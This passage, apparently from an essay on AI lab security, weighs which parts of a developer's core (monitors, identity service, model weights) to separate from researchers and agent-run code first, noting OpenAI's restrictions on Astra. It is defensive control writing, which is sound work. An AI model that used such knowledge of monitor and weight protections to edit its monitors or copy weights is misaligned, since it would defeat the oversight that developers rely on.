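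Of the three parts of the core, model weights would be the most disruptive to researchers if separated. Few researchers need to edit a monitor or administer the identity service, so stricter rules there should rarely interrupt an experiment. Many researchers need model weights every day, and some experiments require a copy on the machine that runs the agent's code. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were of this more disruptive kind. A developer with few engineers to spare could therefore separate its monitors and identity services first, while it works out how to let researchers use weights without being able to copy them.
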